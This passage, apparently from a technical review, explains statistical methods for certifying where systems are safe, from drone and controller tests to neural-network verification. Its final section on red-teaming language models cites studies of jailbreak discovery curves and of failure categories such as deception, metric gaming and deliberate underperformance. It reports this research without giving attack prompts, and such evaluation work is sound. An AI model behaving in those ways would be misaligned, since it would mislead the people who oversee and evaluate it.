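Sometimes testing stops because the budget runs out. Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, applied the method to cancer trials, where the "safe" doses are those that cause severe side effects in at most, say, 30% of patients. Each test gives only a yes or a no. They prove a termination bound of the same form as Gotovos and colleagues', but their simulated example trial ended because it had reached 36 patients. By then the model gave the five doses probabilities of 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.68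 and 0.16 of being within the limit, and the design recommended the fourth. They set the length-scale equal to the whole range of doses, so that the curve would almost always rise steadily. That is reasonable for a drug, whose side effects should increase with the dose, but for a drone's delay it would amount to assuming that the pocket doesn't exist.

### Between grid points and in many dimensions

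A Lipschitz constant can extend a guarantee from a grid to the continuous range around it. Qureshi, Satharasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes*, do this for a robot that maps a hazard such as radiation while avoiding the places where it is strongest. Let d be the largest distance from any point to the nearest grid point. For a score that should stay high, their condition certifies a point x if the nearest grid point x* satisfies

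μ(x*) − √β · √v(x*) − L d ≥ h.

The first two terms give the lower end of the interval at the grid point, and L d is the Lipschitz margin for the distance to x. If the intervals hold at every grid point and L is correct, no unsafe point gets a certificate.

For the drone's grid of eleven delays, d is 0.05. The whole range passes with L = 2, where the margin is 0.1 metres, but nothing passes with L = 100, the value the pocket requires, because the margin is then 5 metres. At that value of L, the tester would need a grid of about 167 points, the same as the number of Lipschitz balls needed. The Gaussian process can predict the results at some of those points without flights, but then the certificate depends on both the kernel and L.

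Qureshi and colleagues also prove an asymptotic result that points well inside the safe region eventually get a certificate if the uncertainty there shrinks fast enough. In practice, their robot steers around circles fitted to the danger zones, and they give no bound on how well those circles match the true zones.

With hundreds of parameters, almost every point is far from every test, so the uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere and the straddle rule becomes little better than random choice. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) restricts most of the search to small boxes called trust regions, each with its own Gaussian process. At every step, the algorithm recentres a box on the point inside it that seems closest to the boundary. It enlarges the box if the predicted scores inside lie on both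 sides of the threshold and shrinks it if they don't. When a box becomes too small, the algorithm discards it and uses the straddle rule over the remaining space to start a new one.

The method was at least as accurate as its competitors on most of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters. On the two largest, the plain straddle search identified almost none of the points above the threshold, and a neural-network method ran out of memory. The trust-region search took seven to eight hours on each. It also used length-scales adjusted for high dimensions, which assume a simpler function.

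Its guarantee is weaker than those results might suggest. For a point outside the trust regions, the label is correct to within ε with probability at least Φ(β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

ε ≤ (β/κ) √(C₁ γ_N / N).

N counts the trust regions started so far, C₁ depends on the noise, and κ measures how close the optimiser gets to the best place for a new region. With β = 1.96, the probability is 97.5% for any one point, which is a much weaker guarantee than a 97.5% chance that all the labels are correct. The theorem also excludes the trust regions themselves, which the algorithm places on the boundary. Ngo and colleagues argue that these regions take up an insignificant share of the volume. That is a good answer for a tester who wants a map that is right at most points, but a poor one for finding where failure begins.

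### Larger safe sets from a local model

A Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope in the whole space everywhere, while a Gaussian process has little uncertainty near its data. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this difference on computing a safe set, the set of starting states from which some choice of controls keeps a system out of danger. An older method computes this set from measurements of the system's motion and a single Lipschitz constant. The paper's method replaces the constant with a Gaussian process.

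In the first test, the system had two state variables and one control, and both methods used the same 100 noise-free measurements. The older method recovered 51.3% of the true safe set. One version of the new method guarantees safety only on the grid of states and controls that the numerical solver uses, and the other guarantees it over the continuous range.

| Stated confidence | Recovered, grid guarantee | Recovered, continuous guarantee |
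|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 68.3% | 48.7% |

The gain of 17 to 27 percentage points therefore applies to the grid guarantee. With the continuous guarantee, most of it disappears at high confidence, and at 99.9% the older method recovers slightly more. Oh and colleagues gave the older method a Lipschitz constant computed from the true system, which a tester would not have. But they also drew the true system from the same Gaussian process that their own method assumed, which guaranteed that its kernel was correct. Some of the gain probably also comes from the choice of controls, since the older method considers only those that appear in the data.

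The second test used a system of random polynomials, which did not come from the assumed model. The older method recovered 11.4% of the safe set, while the new one recovered 92.4% with a squared-exponential kernel and 57.0% with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which allows rougher functions. All of these estimated sets lay inside the true safe set. The smoother kernel did better because polynomials are very smooth. On a system with a small, hidden failure region, the same smoothness assumption could have caused the larger set to include unsafe points.

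### When the kernel is wrong

In safe Bayesian optimisation, an engineer tunes a machine by trying only settings that a Gaussian process labels safe, so a wrong kernel can produce false labels that lead to actual safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports violations in 12.57% of simulation runs in which the length-scale was four times too long. It also describes a simulation with the wrong type of kernel but the right length-scale, and suggests that the length-scale matters more than the kernel type in such a setting.

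Some proofs treat the score as a fixed function rather than a random draw. They require an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points to experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant violations. It concludes that algorithms relying on such a bound can't currently be made safe in practice. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the noise assumptions and the calibration of the kernel must also be right.

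Separate failure pockets are hard to find for the same reason. A search samples untested areas only if its model is uncertain there, and a long length-scale removes that uncertainty. Jumps in the score are less of a problem if they change the verdict from one test to the next. If the drone passes at a delay of 0.4 and fails at 0.5, the search will look for the boundary between them even though the model wrongly predicts a gradual change. On Bryan and colleagues' function, which had jumps of this kind, straddle needed about an eighth as many tests as random sampling. But if the score drops and recovers between two tests, the data won't show it.

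One remedy is to assume a shorter length-scale than the data suggest. This is more cautious but requires more tests, because their spacing must shrink in proportion to ℓ. A length-scale five times shorter takes about five times as many evenly spaced tests with one parameter and nearly ten million times as many with ten. An independent Lipschitz bound limits how much the function can change between grid points, but it doesn't correct wrong intervals at the grid points, and no finite L exists if the function has a true jump.

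Another remedy is to keep exploring no matter what the model predicts. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, choose tests that should enlarge the region labelled above the threshold, and add a term that favours uncertain points. They guarantee that the search explores in the limit "regardless of the prior misspecification", but after a finite number of tests the labels still depend on the model. A tester who doubts the kernel can instead check the finished map with fresh random tests, as Curcio and colleagues did with their controllers. Those tests bound only how often failures occur in the declared region, but the bound holds for any length-scale.

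## Guarantees from fresh random tests, without convergence

To check a finished map, the tester freezes the region and draws new inputs independently from a stated distribution inside it. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many parameters the system has.

### Counting clean tests

Let p be the unknown probability that a random draw from the frozen region fails. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the tester approves the region only if every test passes, and accepts at most a 5% chance of approving one that fails more than 1% of the time. Higher failure rates make a clean record less likely, so it is enough that 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. For a tolerated failure rate ε and a chance of error δ, the condition is

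n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean tests, and certifying at most 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires relatively few extra tests (688 instead of 299 for the 1% bound), while a tenfold lower failure rate always requires about ten times as many tests.

If k of the n tests fail, the tester can use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

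Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j} = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. Statistical software finds p as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. With k = 0, the sum is (1 − p)^n and the zero-failure formula returns. Keeping the bound at 1% takes 473 tests if one fails and 628 if two do.

The tester has to fix n in advance. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the region two chances to pass, which raises the chance of a wrong approval from 5% to about 7.6%. The tester also cannot cut the failed input out of the region and count the other 298 tests as clean, because the new region was chosen using those draws and needs new ones. A tester who expects to try up to ten regions can allow each a 0.5% chance of wrong approval, which takes 528 clean tests per region.

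This method needs many tests when failures are very rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need to run more random episodes than were used in training. They also imagine a car company that accepts at most one accident per 100 million miles. It would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident, by the zero-failure formula.

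### Holdout tests, scenario optimization and conformal prediction

Engineers who estimate reachable sets have three common ways to guarantee a bound on the probability that a new random outcome falls outside the estimated set, which is the dangerous error for a reachable set. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, April 2026) shows how the three are related.

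In the holdout method described above, the tester builds the set from one batch of outcomes, freezes it, draws a fresh batch, counts how many of the new outcomes fall outside the set, and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula.

Scenario optimization uses a single batch both to build the set and to certify it. The tester picks a family of shapes with d adjustable numbers, such as ellipses, and computes the smallest one that contains all N outcomes. If the optimization problem is convex, at most d of the outcomes determine the answer, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The probability that the set misses more than a share ε of new outcomes is then at most

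Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

This is the Clopper-Pearson sum for d − 1 failures, so each adjustable number after the first weakens the bound as much as a failed test would. An ellipse in the plane has five such numbers and needs 913 draws for a 1% bound at 95% confidence. An ellipsoid in twelve dimensions has 90 and needs about 10,600 draws, far fewer than geometric guarantees require. The tester can also discard a few outlying outcomes to get a smaller set, but the bound is then weaker.

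Conformal prediction resizes an existing set:

1. Draw K fresh outcomes and give each a score for how far outside the set it lies, with negative scores for outcomes inside.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in place (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
3. Move the edge of the set to that score.

The method assumes that the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new outcome is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls inside the resized set with probability at least 1 − α.

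That probability is an average over all the batches the tester might have drawn. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 outcomes and a target of 95%, the set covers less than 95% for 43.6% of batches. A tester who will use only one set needs a guarantee for that set, and can get it by choosing a higher score in step 2, which with 100 outcomes is the second largest instead of the fifth largest. In 1,000 repetitions of their experiment, this change cut the share of batches with too little coverage from 44.2% to 3.7% and made the final set 27% larger.

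Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated chaotic oscillator at a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 outcomes and checked it with fresh ones. With 1,500 fresh outcomes, the average upper bound on the probability of an outcome falling outside the ellipse was 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000, the average bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

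The gap comes from letting α depend on the number of misses in their comparison. A conformal guarantee requires the tester to choose α before seeing the data, so they had to make the guarantee hold for every possible number of misses at once. They say an earlier paper wrongly omitted this correction. A tester who fixes α beforehand doesn't need it.

Scenario optimization and conformal prediction produced nearly identical sets from 72,347 draws. With 1,047 draws, the conformal set was much smaller because it left out about 50 outcomes, while the scenario set left out only six. The conformal set could leave out more because it needed 95% coverage only on average, whereas the scenario set needed at least 95% coverage with near certainty.

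Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization when the engineer still has to choose the set. A region from an adversarial search can have any shape, so the holdout method suits it best.

All three leave some probability of failure even when the system is deterministic. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Lipschitz grids, which can give certainty for such systems but need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

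### Weighting adversarial tests

None of these formulas works with adversarially chosen tests. A search that moves towards long delays because the drone's clearance falls there could pass 299 tests with no chance of hitting a pocket at 0.40. Adversarial search can also make the failure rate look too high, because a search like the one in Moss and colleagues' runway tests finds far more failures than ordinary operation would produce.

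Importance weighting corrects for the bias if the tester draws at random from a known distribution, however skewed. Let μ(x) be the density of input x in ordinary operation and q(x) its density in the tests. Each failure then counts as w(x) = μ(x)/q(x) failures. The expected value of a weighted result is

∫ fail(x) · (μ(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ fail(x) μ(x) dx,

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The right-hand side is the failure rate in ordinary operation, so the estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

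Suppose the drone's delays are uniform in operation, and the tester suspects failures between 0.3 and 0.5. The tester takes half the draws from that range and half from the whole interval. The pocket between 0.40 and 0.41 now gets 3% of the draws instead of 1%, so each failure there counts as a third of a failure. The chance that a hundred tests all miss the pocket drops from 37% to 5%. But if the pocket lies outside the suspected range, it gets only 0.5% of the draws, and the chance of missing it rises to 61%.

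Choosing q is difficult when a good system fails too rarely to show where its weaknesses are. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by training a neural network to predict failures, using records of earlier versions of the agent that failed more often. They then drew more starting conditions where the network predicted failure. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a simulated car.

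They measured this reliability against true failure rates, which they had estimated from millions of ordinary episodes. A tester without such a reference can't tell how far off the estimate is. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some dangerous conditions, a limited sample will often underestimate the risk. This happens because most samples then contain none of the rare failures that should carry large weights.

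Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, supply the missing bound. They take a share α of the draws from a suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary operation, as in the drone example, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Let Z̄ be the average of the N weighted results and V their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

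Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

The first test of the weighted bound used a car braking behind another car. The supposedly safe region was based on hard braking, but the simulated car braked gently and crashed from 0.845% of starting states. The gap between the weighted bound and this figure shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the Clopper-Pearson bound from ordinary draws. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the gain was small. After a million draws, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%.

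The faster rate on the braking example can't last. Most of the ordinary draws pass, so the variance V settles above zero and the square-root term eventually dominates. The weighted bound is also loose when every test passes. The first two terms are zero in that case, but with α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term takes about 1,720 tests to fall to 1%. Counting only the tests drawn from ordinary operation works better, since 299 of those are enough for the same 1% bound.

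Researchers now apply similar methods to language models, which can give a different answer each time they receive the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports prompts for which a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples. It estimates the probability of harm for a given prompt by sampling from a less safe model and weighting the results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to turn harmful.

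### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, refuse or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for the failure boundary with fresh random tests to decide whether a trained controller may run an industrial plant. It applies the method to a simulated paper machine and to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

On the paper machine, each input fixes a level of sensor noise, a delay and a drift. The score falls when the controller breaks limits often, does very badly in its worst cases or recovers slowly, and a score below 0.8 is a failure. A "deployment contract" states the distribution of conditions that the controller must handle, 70% of them normal and 30% stressful. A controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from the contract. The method has four steps:

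1. **Search.** Fit a Gaussian process to the scores and run the next test where −|μ(x) − h| + β√v(x) + γw(x) is highest. The first two terms are a form of the straddle rule. The third favours conditions that are common under the contract, so the search concentrates on the parts of the boundary that the plant is likely to meet.
2. **Predict.** Feed a summary of the search results to a neural network, trained on 200 other controllers, which outputs a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.
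3. **Calibrate.** Repeat the first two steps for 500 further controllers. Then test each of them on fresh draws from the contract and label it y = 1 if it is unsafe and y = 0 if it is safe. Its calibration score is max(0, y − p̂), which is large when the network underrates an unsafe controller. Let q be the 451st smallest of the 500 scores.
4. **Decide.** Deploy the new controller if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05, refuse it if p̂ > 0.05, and otherwise abstain. After an abstention, the plant runs on a conventional controller.

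The guarantee follows from the conformal ranking argument. If the new controller is exchangeable with the 500, its calibration score exceeds q with probability at most 10%. Deployment requires both p̂ and q to be at most 0.05, so an unsafe controller that passes would have a score of at least 0.95, which exceeds q. The probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe is therefore at most 10%.

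This argument doesn't require the search to have converged, because a poor search also produces poor predictions for the calibration controllers. That tends to raise q, and the rule approves nothing once q passes 0.05. The argument does require exchangeable controllers and fresh labels. Jang and colleagues trained their calibration controllers with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. An engineer who trains fifty controllers and submits only the best breaks exchangeability. Reusing the search's tests as labels would also invalidate the guarantee, because those tests cluster around the boundary.

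In the experiments, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best baseline. The method gave a definite verdict on 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest. Its search took 152 simulated runs per controller, while two competing methods took 280 and 320. Much of that saving comes from searching for the boundary at all, since a plain straddle search, which also targets the boundary, took 185. Abstaining mattered more for safety, since without that option 16.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe.

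The theorem does not bound the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. Suppose the rule approves 20 controllers out of 100, and 10 of those 20 are unsafe. Then 10% of all controllers are both approved and unsafe, which satisfies the theorem's guarantee, but half of the approved ones are unsafe. The 4.4% figure was measured on two simulators and depends on the contract being right. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, it rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with regular recalibration.

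A plain holdout test gives a stronger guarantee with about as many runs per controller, and it needs no calibration controllers. If an engineer draws 153 fresh conditions from the contract and sees at most three failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound shows with 95% confidence that this particular controller fails in at most 5% of conditions. The bound holds even if the engineer picked the controller as the best of fifty, provided the draws come after the choice. Jang and colleagues recommend at least 500 fresh conditions per label, or 250,000 runs for 500 controllers, which the figure of 152 does not include. Unlike the holdout test, their search maps where each controller fails.

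Even with the holdout test, the share of approved controllers that are unsafe depends partly on how many unsafe controllers engineers submit.

### Safe boxes for neural networks

A holdout test gives one failure rate for a whole region. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) applies the zero-failure bound repeatedly to find where a neural network is safe. Its algorithm, ε-ProVe, starts with one box that contains all permitted inputs and draws n random points in it. If every point is safe, it labels the box safe, and if every point fails, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and tests both halves with new draws. When a mixed box reaches a minimum size, the algorithm stops cutting it and leaves it out of the safe set.

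If a box contains more than a share 1 − R of unsafe inputs, n draws all pass with probability below R^n. To make the guarantee hold for m boxes at once with confidence α, Marzari and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

With R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, about 3,250 draws per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes. They used 3,500.

On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the input space. An exact method took almost four hours and found that 79.1% was safe. For a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the algorithm found 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the inputs. The true safe share, estimated from a million random draws, was about 99.3%. In two other cases the algorithm labelled the whole input space safe, and a formal verifier confirmed there were no failures.

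The guarantee alone would not have ruled out failures in those two cases, since up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may be unsafe. If the drone's failure pocket filled 0.01% of the range of delays, 3,500 draws would miss it about 70% of the time. In those runs, ε-ProVe would return the whole range as a single safe box.

Later methods also divide the input space but choose the pieces differently. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) adapts ideas from random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees. It describes the safe region with fewer pieces and gives probabilistic guarantees on how much of the region they cover and how few unsafe inputs they include. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples near the safety boundary to decide where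 to divide the space and then compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe.

### Changed conditions and disturbed data

All these guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the draws, and a system in use may face a different one. Huang and colleagues simulated a system with five state variables, using random starting states and random control inputs, and calibrated boxes to contain its whole path with 95% probability. The boxes contained 97.7% of new paths generated the same way, but only 11.3% of paths that began at a corner of the permitted starting set and used a constant extreme input.

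Their remedy is to calibrate only a model's prediction error. They fit a linear model to the data and compute the sets of states it could predict from any permitted start and input. They then enlarge these sets by a margin for this error, which they size using conformal prediction. If the model is accurate, the error comes almost entirely from random noise, which doesn't depend on how the inputs are chosen. The enlarged sets contained at least 99.98% of paths under every change they tried, but had about six times the volume of the boxes.

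The proof for a new controller needs a bound on the model's error, which Huang and colleagues cannot yet obtain from data. The noise must also stay the same as during calibration, so a drone calibrated in calm weather has no guarantee in a storm.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) assumes that an adversary or noise can move any path by up to a distance R. It uses a form of scenario optimization that tries to fit every disturbed version of each sampled path inside the set. The optimization may leave some paths outside to keep the set small, at a penalty that the engineer chooses. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that a new path leaves the set after the worst disturbance of up to R. The bound weakens as more sampled paths touch the set's edge or fall outside.

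The same tolerance gives some protection against a changed distribution. Let ε̄ be the bound from the theorem, and suppose the new distribution lies within Wasserstein distance μ̃ of the old one. This means that one can turn the old distribution into the new one by moving probability an average distance of at most μ̃. At most a share μ̃/R of the probability can then move farther than R, and the theorem already covers the rest. So a path from the new distribution leaves the set with probability at most

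ε̄ + μ̃/R.

If R is ten times μ̃, the shift adds ten percentage points to the bound. A larger R reduces this term but makes the set larger. In simulations with slightly shifted starting states and noise, the observed rate stayed below the bound for all three shapes that Pantazis and Chong tried. They acknowledge that the added term can become large when the distributions differ significantly.

### An adversary inside the certified region

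A drone whose failure pocket fills 0.1% of the range of delays will pass 299 random tests about 74% of the time. The tester can then correctly certify that at most 1% of flights fail. The pocket can still lie in the middle of the certified region, far from any known failure, because a small failure rate limits that distance only if every neighbourhood holds some minimum share of the probability. When delays vary at random, about one flight in a thousand hits the wall, but someone who finds the pocket and can lengthen the delay by interfering with the radio link can crash every flight.

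Such a failure can be much easier to find than its rarity suggests. About 30,000 random episodes without a fall would have correctly certified that Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell less than once in 10,000 episodes. An adversary needed a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall. It drew batches of starting positions from the ordinary distribution and used the one in each batch that their failure predictor rated most dangerous. To certify the humanoid against this adversary, a tester would have to choose starting positions the same way, and the result would no longer hold once the adversary found a better predictor.

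## What red-teaming coverage claims establish

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. With language models, people or other models write prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, and a human or automated judge decides which attempts succeeded. A red-teaming report usually gives the number of failures found and some measure of coverage, meaning how widely the team looked. Coverage describes the prompts that were tried and does not by itself show how the model would respond to others.

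### What coverage measures

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score coverage over six categories of failure: gaming a metric, deceptive behaviour, leaking private data, deliberate underperformance, misuse of tools, and manipulation of the model's written reasoning. A detector gives each prompt p a score V_j(p) for each category j. For a set A of attack prompts, the coverage is

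C(A) = (1/6) × (number of categories j in which some prompt in A has V_j(p) > τ_j),

where τ_j is the detection threshold for category j.

Their automated search found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and scored 6/6 because it found failures in all six categories. When they dropped the requirement to cover the categories, the search still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. The score therefore reflects how widely the failures are spread, which the failure count does not. However, a model with no failures would score 0/6 no matter how long the search ran.

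Other teams count the categories or attack families they have tried, whether or not anything failed. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), for example, starts from written policies on what a model must not do and aims for prompts that cover many unsafe categories and vary in meaning. In a quality-diversity search, the tester makes a grid of, say, kinds of harm by styles of attack, and keeps the most effective prompt found for each cell. Coverage is then the share of cells filled. Testers can also measure spread with embeddings, which represent each text as a point so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

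Prompt diversity and category coverage are different. In Wei and colleagues' system, removing the diversity requirement cut a separate diversity score from 0.81 to 0.42. Removing the category requirement left the score at 0.78, but the search then found failures in only two of the six categories.

### Full coverage at any failure rate

Suppose a grid has ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. In every cell, one model fails on one prompt in a million and another fails on half. A search good enough to find the one-in-a-million prompts fills all 100 cells for both models, so both get 100% coverage even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 500,000.

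A full grid with no failures can also mislead if the prompts were hand-picked. Suppose the tester takes one prompt per cell from a published list, and the developer has trained the model to refuse everything on that list. All 100 tests pass, but the model may fail on nearly every other prompt in every cell. If the tester had drawn each prompt at random from its cell, the 100 passes would at least put an upper bound on the average failure rate, as 100 clean random flights do for the drone.

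Spread in an embedding space doesn't rule out failures between the tests either, because a diversity score comes with no Lipschitz constant.

### Discovery curves and the next new failure

A discovery curve plots what a red team has found against the effort it has spent. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily language-model agents assist with illicit tasks, draws one by trying attack strategies in sequence on each harmful goal. If S is the number of the first strategy that succeeds, the curve is

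Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s),

the probability of a success within the first s strategies. S is infinite if every strategy in the budget fails. The curve separates models that a final success rate would lump together. Two models might both give in on 80% of goals, one after two strategies and the other after ten.

Most discovery curves eventually flatten. Wei and colleagues found 47 failures with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit, which at their reported efficiency means about 4,700 prompts. The curve would look the same whether the search had found most of the existing failures or had stopped producing new kinds of prompts.

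Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is still missing. Suppose a tester makes n independent draws from a fixed distribution and sorts the results into types, and f₁ of those types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw shows a new type is

U ≈ f₁ / n.

The reason is that if one test is set aside, its result is new relative to the others exactly when no other test showed the same type. This is true of f₁ of the n tests, so the next test should show a new type about f₁/n of the time. With 1,000 tests and five types seen only once, the estimate is 0.5%.

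*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme borrowed the idea from ecologists, who use the rare species in their traps to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, the species can be paths through the program's code. If fuzzing has found no error, the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour serves as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals an error.

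That bound holds on average over many campaigns but can fail in a single one. For example, a campaign might test the drone with the 1% failure pocket at 100 random delays and record two types of result, "clears the wall" and "hits the wall". In 37% of such campaigns, the drone never hits the wall. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the next flight has a 1% chance of showing a new type. In another 37%, the drone hits the wall once, so the estimate is 1%, although no new type remains to be found. Averaged over all campaigns, the estimate is 0.370% and the true chance of a new type is 0.366%.

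*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from beta testers and calls it a conservative upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true figure in 47% of samples, so a developer relying on a single sample could easily have understated the risk. The zero-failure bound suits a single campaign better. After 100 random tests with no failures, it gives a failure rate of at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

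The meaning of f₁/n also depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's figure applies to the fuzzer's next input, while a figure from beta testers applies to the next user. A red team's figure would apply to the red team's next prompt. Both researchers also require a record of every encounter with a defect, because a list with one entry per defect omits the repeats. Red-teaming reports often contain lists of this kind. Wei and colleagues count 47 failures, all distinct, so applying the formula to their list would give 47/47, or 1, which would imply that the next failure is certain to be new.

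### When the search learns from its results

Böhme's method assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays roughly constant during a campaign. This holds for a fuzzer that generates some inputs more often than others, as long as those frequencies don't change. Many fuzzers break the assumption because they keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, which raises the chance of reaching neighbouring code.

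Ten minutes into Böhme's trial on an image-processing library, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had suddenly reached new code. Böhme found that such errors shrank in longer campaigns and thought the results promising.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates fall well below the true risk when the fuzzer adapts, because its chance of hitting a particular error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might actually need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators that account for this effect.

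Adaptive red-teaming can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose a team has run 500 prompts and seen ten types of failure exactly once, for an estimate of 2%. It then finds a role-playing prompt that works and generates 500 variants, all of which produce one familiar type. The estimate drops to 10/1,000, or 1%, though the team has learned nothing about other failures. A search that discards prompts resembling earlier ones finds most types only once, so the estimate stays high even when few types remain undiscovered. Böhme excludes tools that take a new path with every test for essentially this reason.

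The estimate can also jump when one test reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose hundredth run enters an unexplored section. The number of code elements seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the formula returns 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth of its previous value. A red team whose judge can assign several failure types to one long reply could use the same correction.

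Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, but for slightly different questions. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed Good-Turing estimator to estimate how much a model knows beyond what it has shown, such as how many theorems it knows. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions a study that judged the completeness of a language-model security audit by capture-recapture, which compares the findings of separate searches. Suppose one team finds 20 types of failure and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's types, so it has probably found about half of all types, which puts the total at about 30. But if both teams work from the same published jailbreaks, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The two lists alone can't show whether the searches were independent.

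### What a clean benchmark is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses elementary probability to work out how much weight to give an evaluation that finds no failures. She works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, so her employer may have an interest in which kinds of testing look worthwhile, but the calculations are easy to check.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. If it is unsafe, it produces harm on a share p of test prompts. If it is acceptably safe, it does so on a smaller share rp, and she usually takes r to be one half. The likelihood ratio of a null result on n independent prompts is

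Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ.

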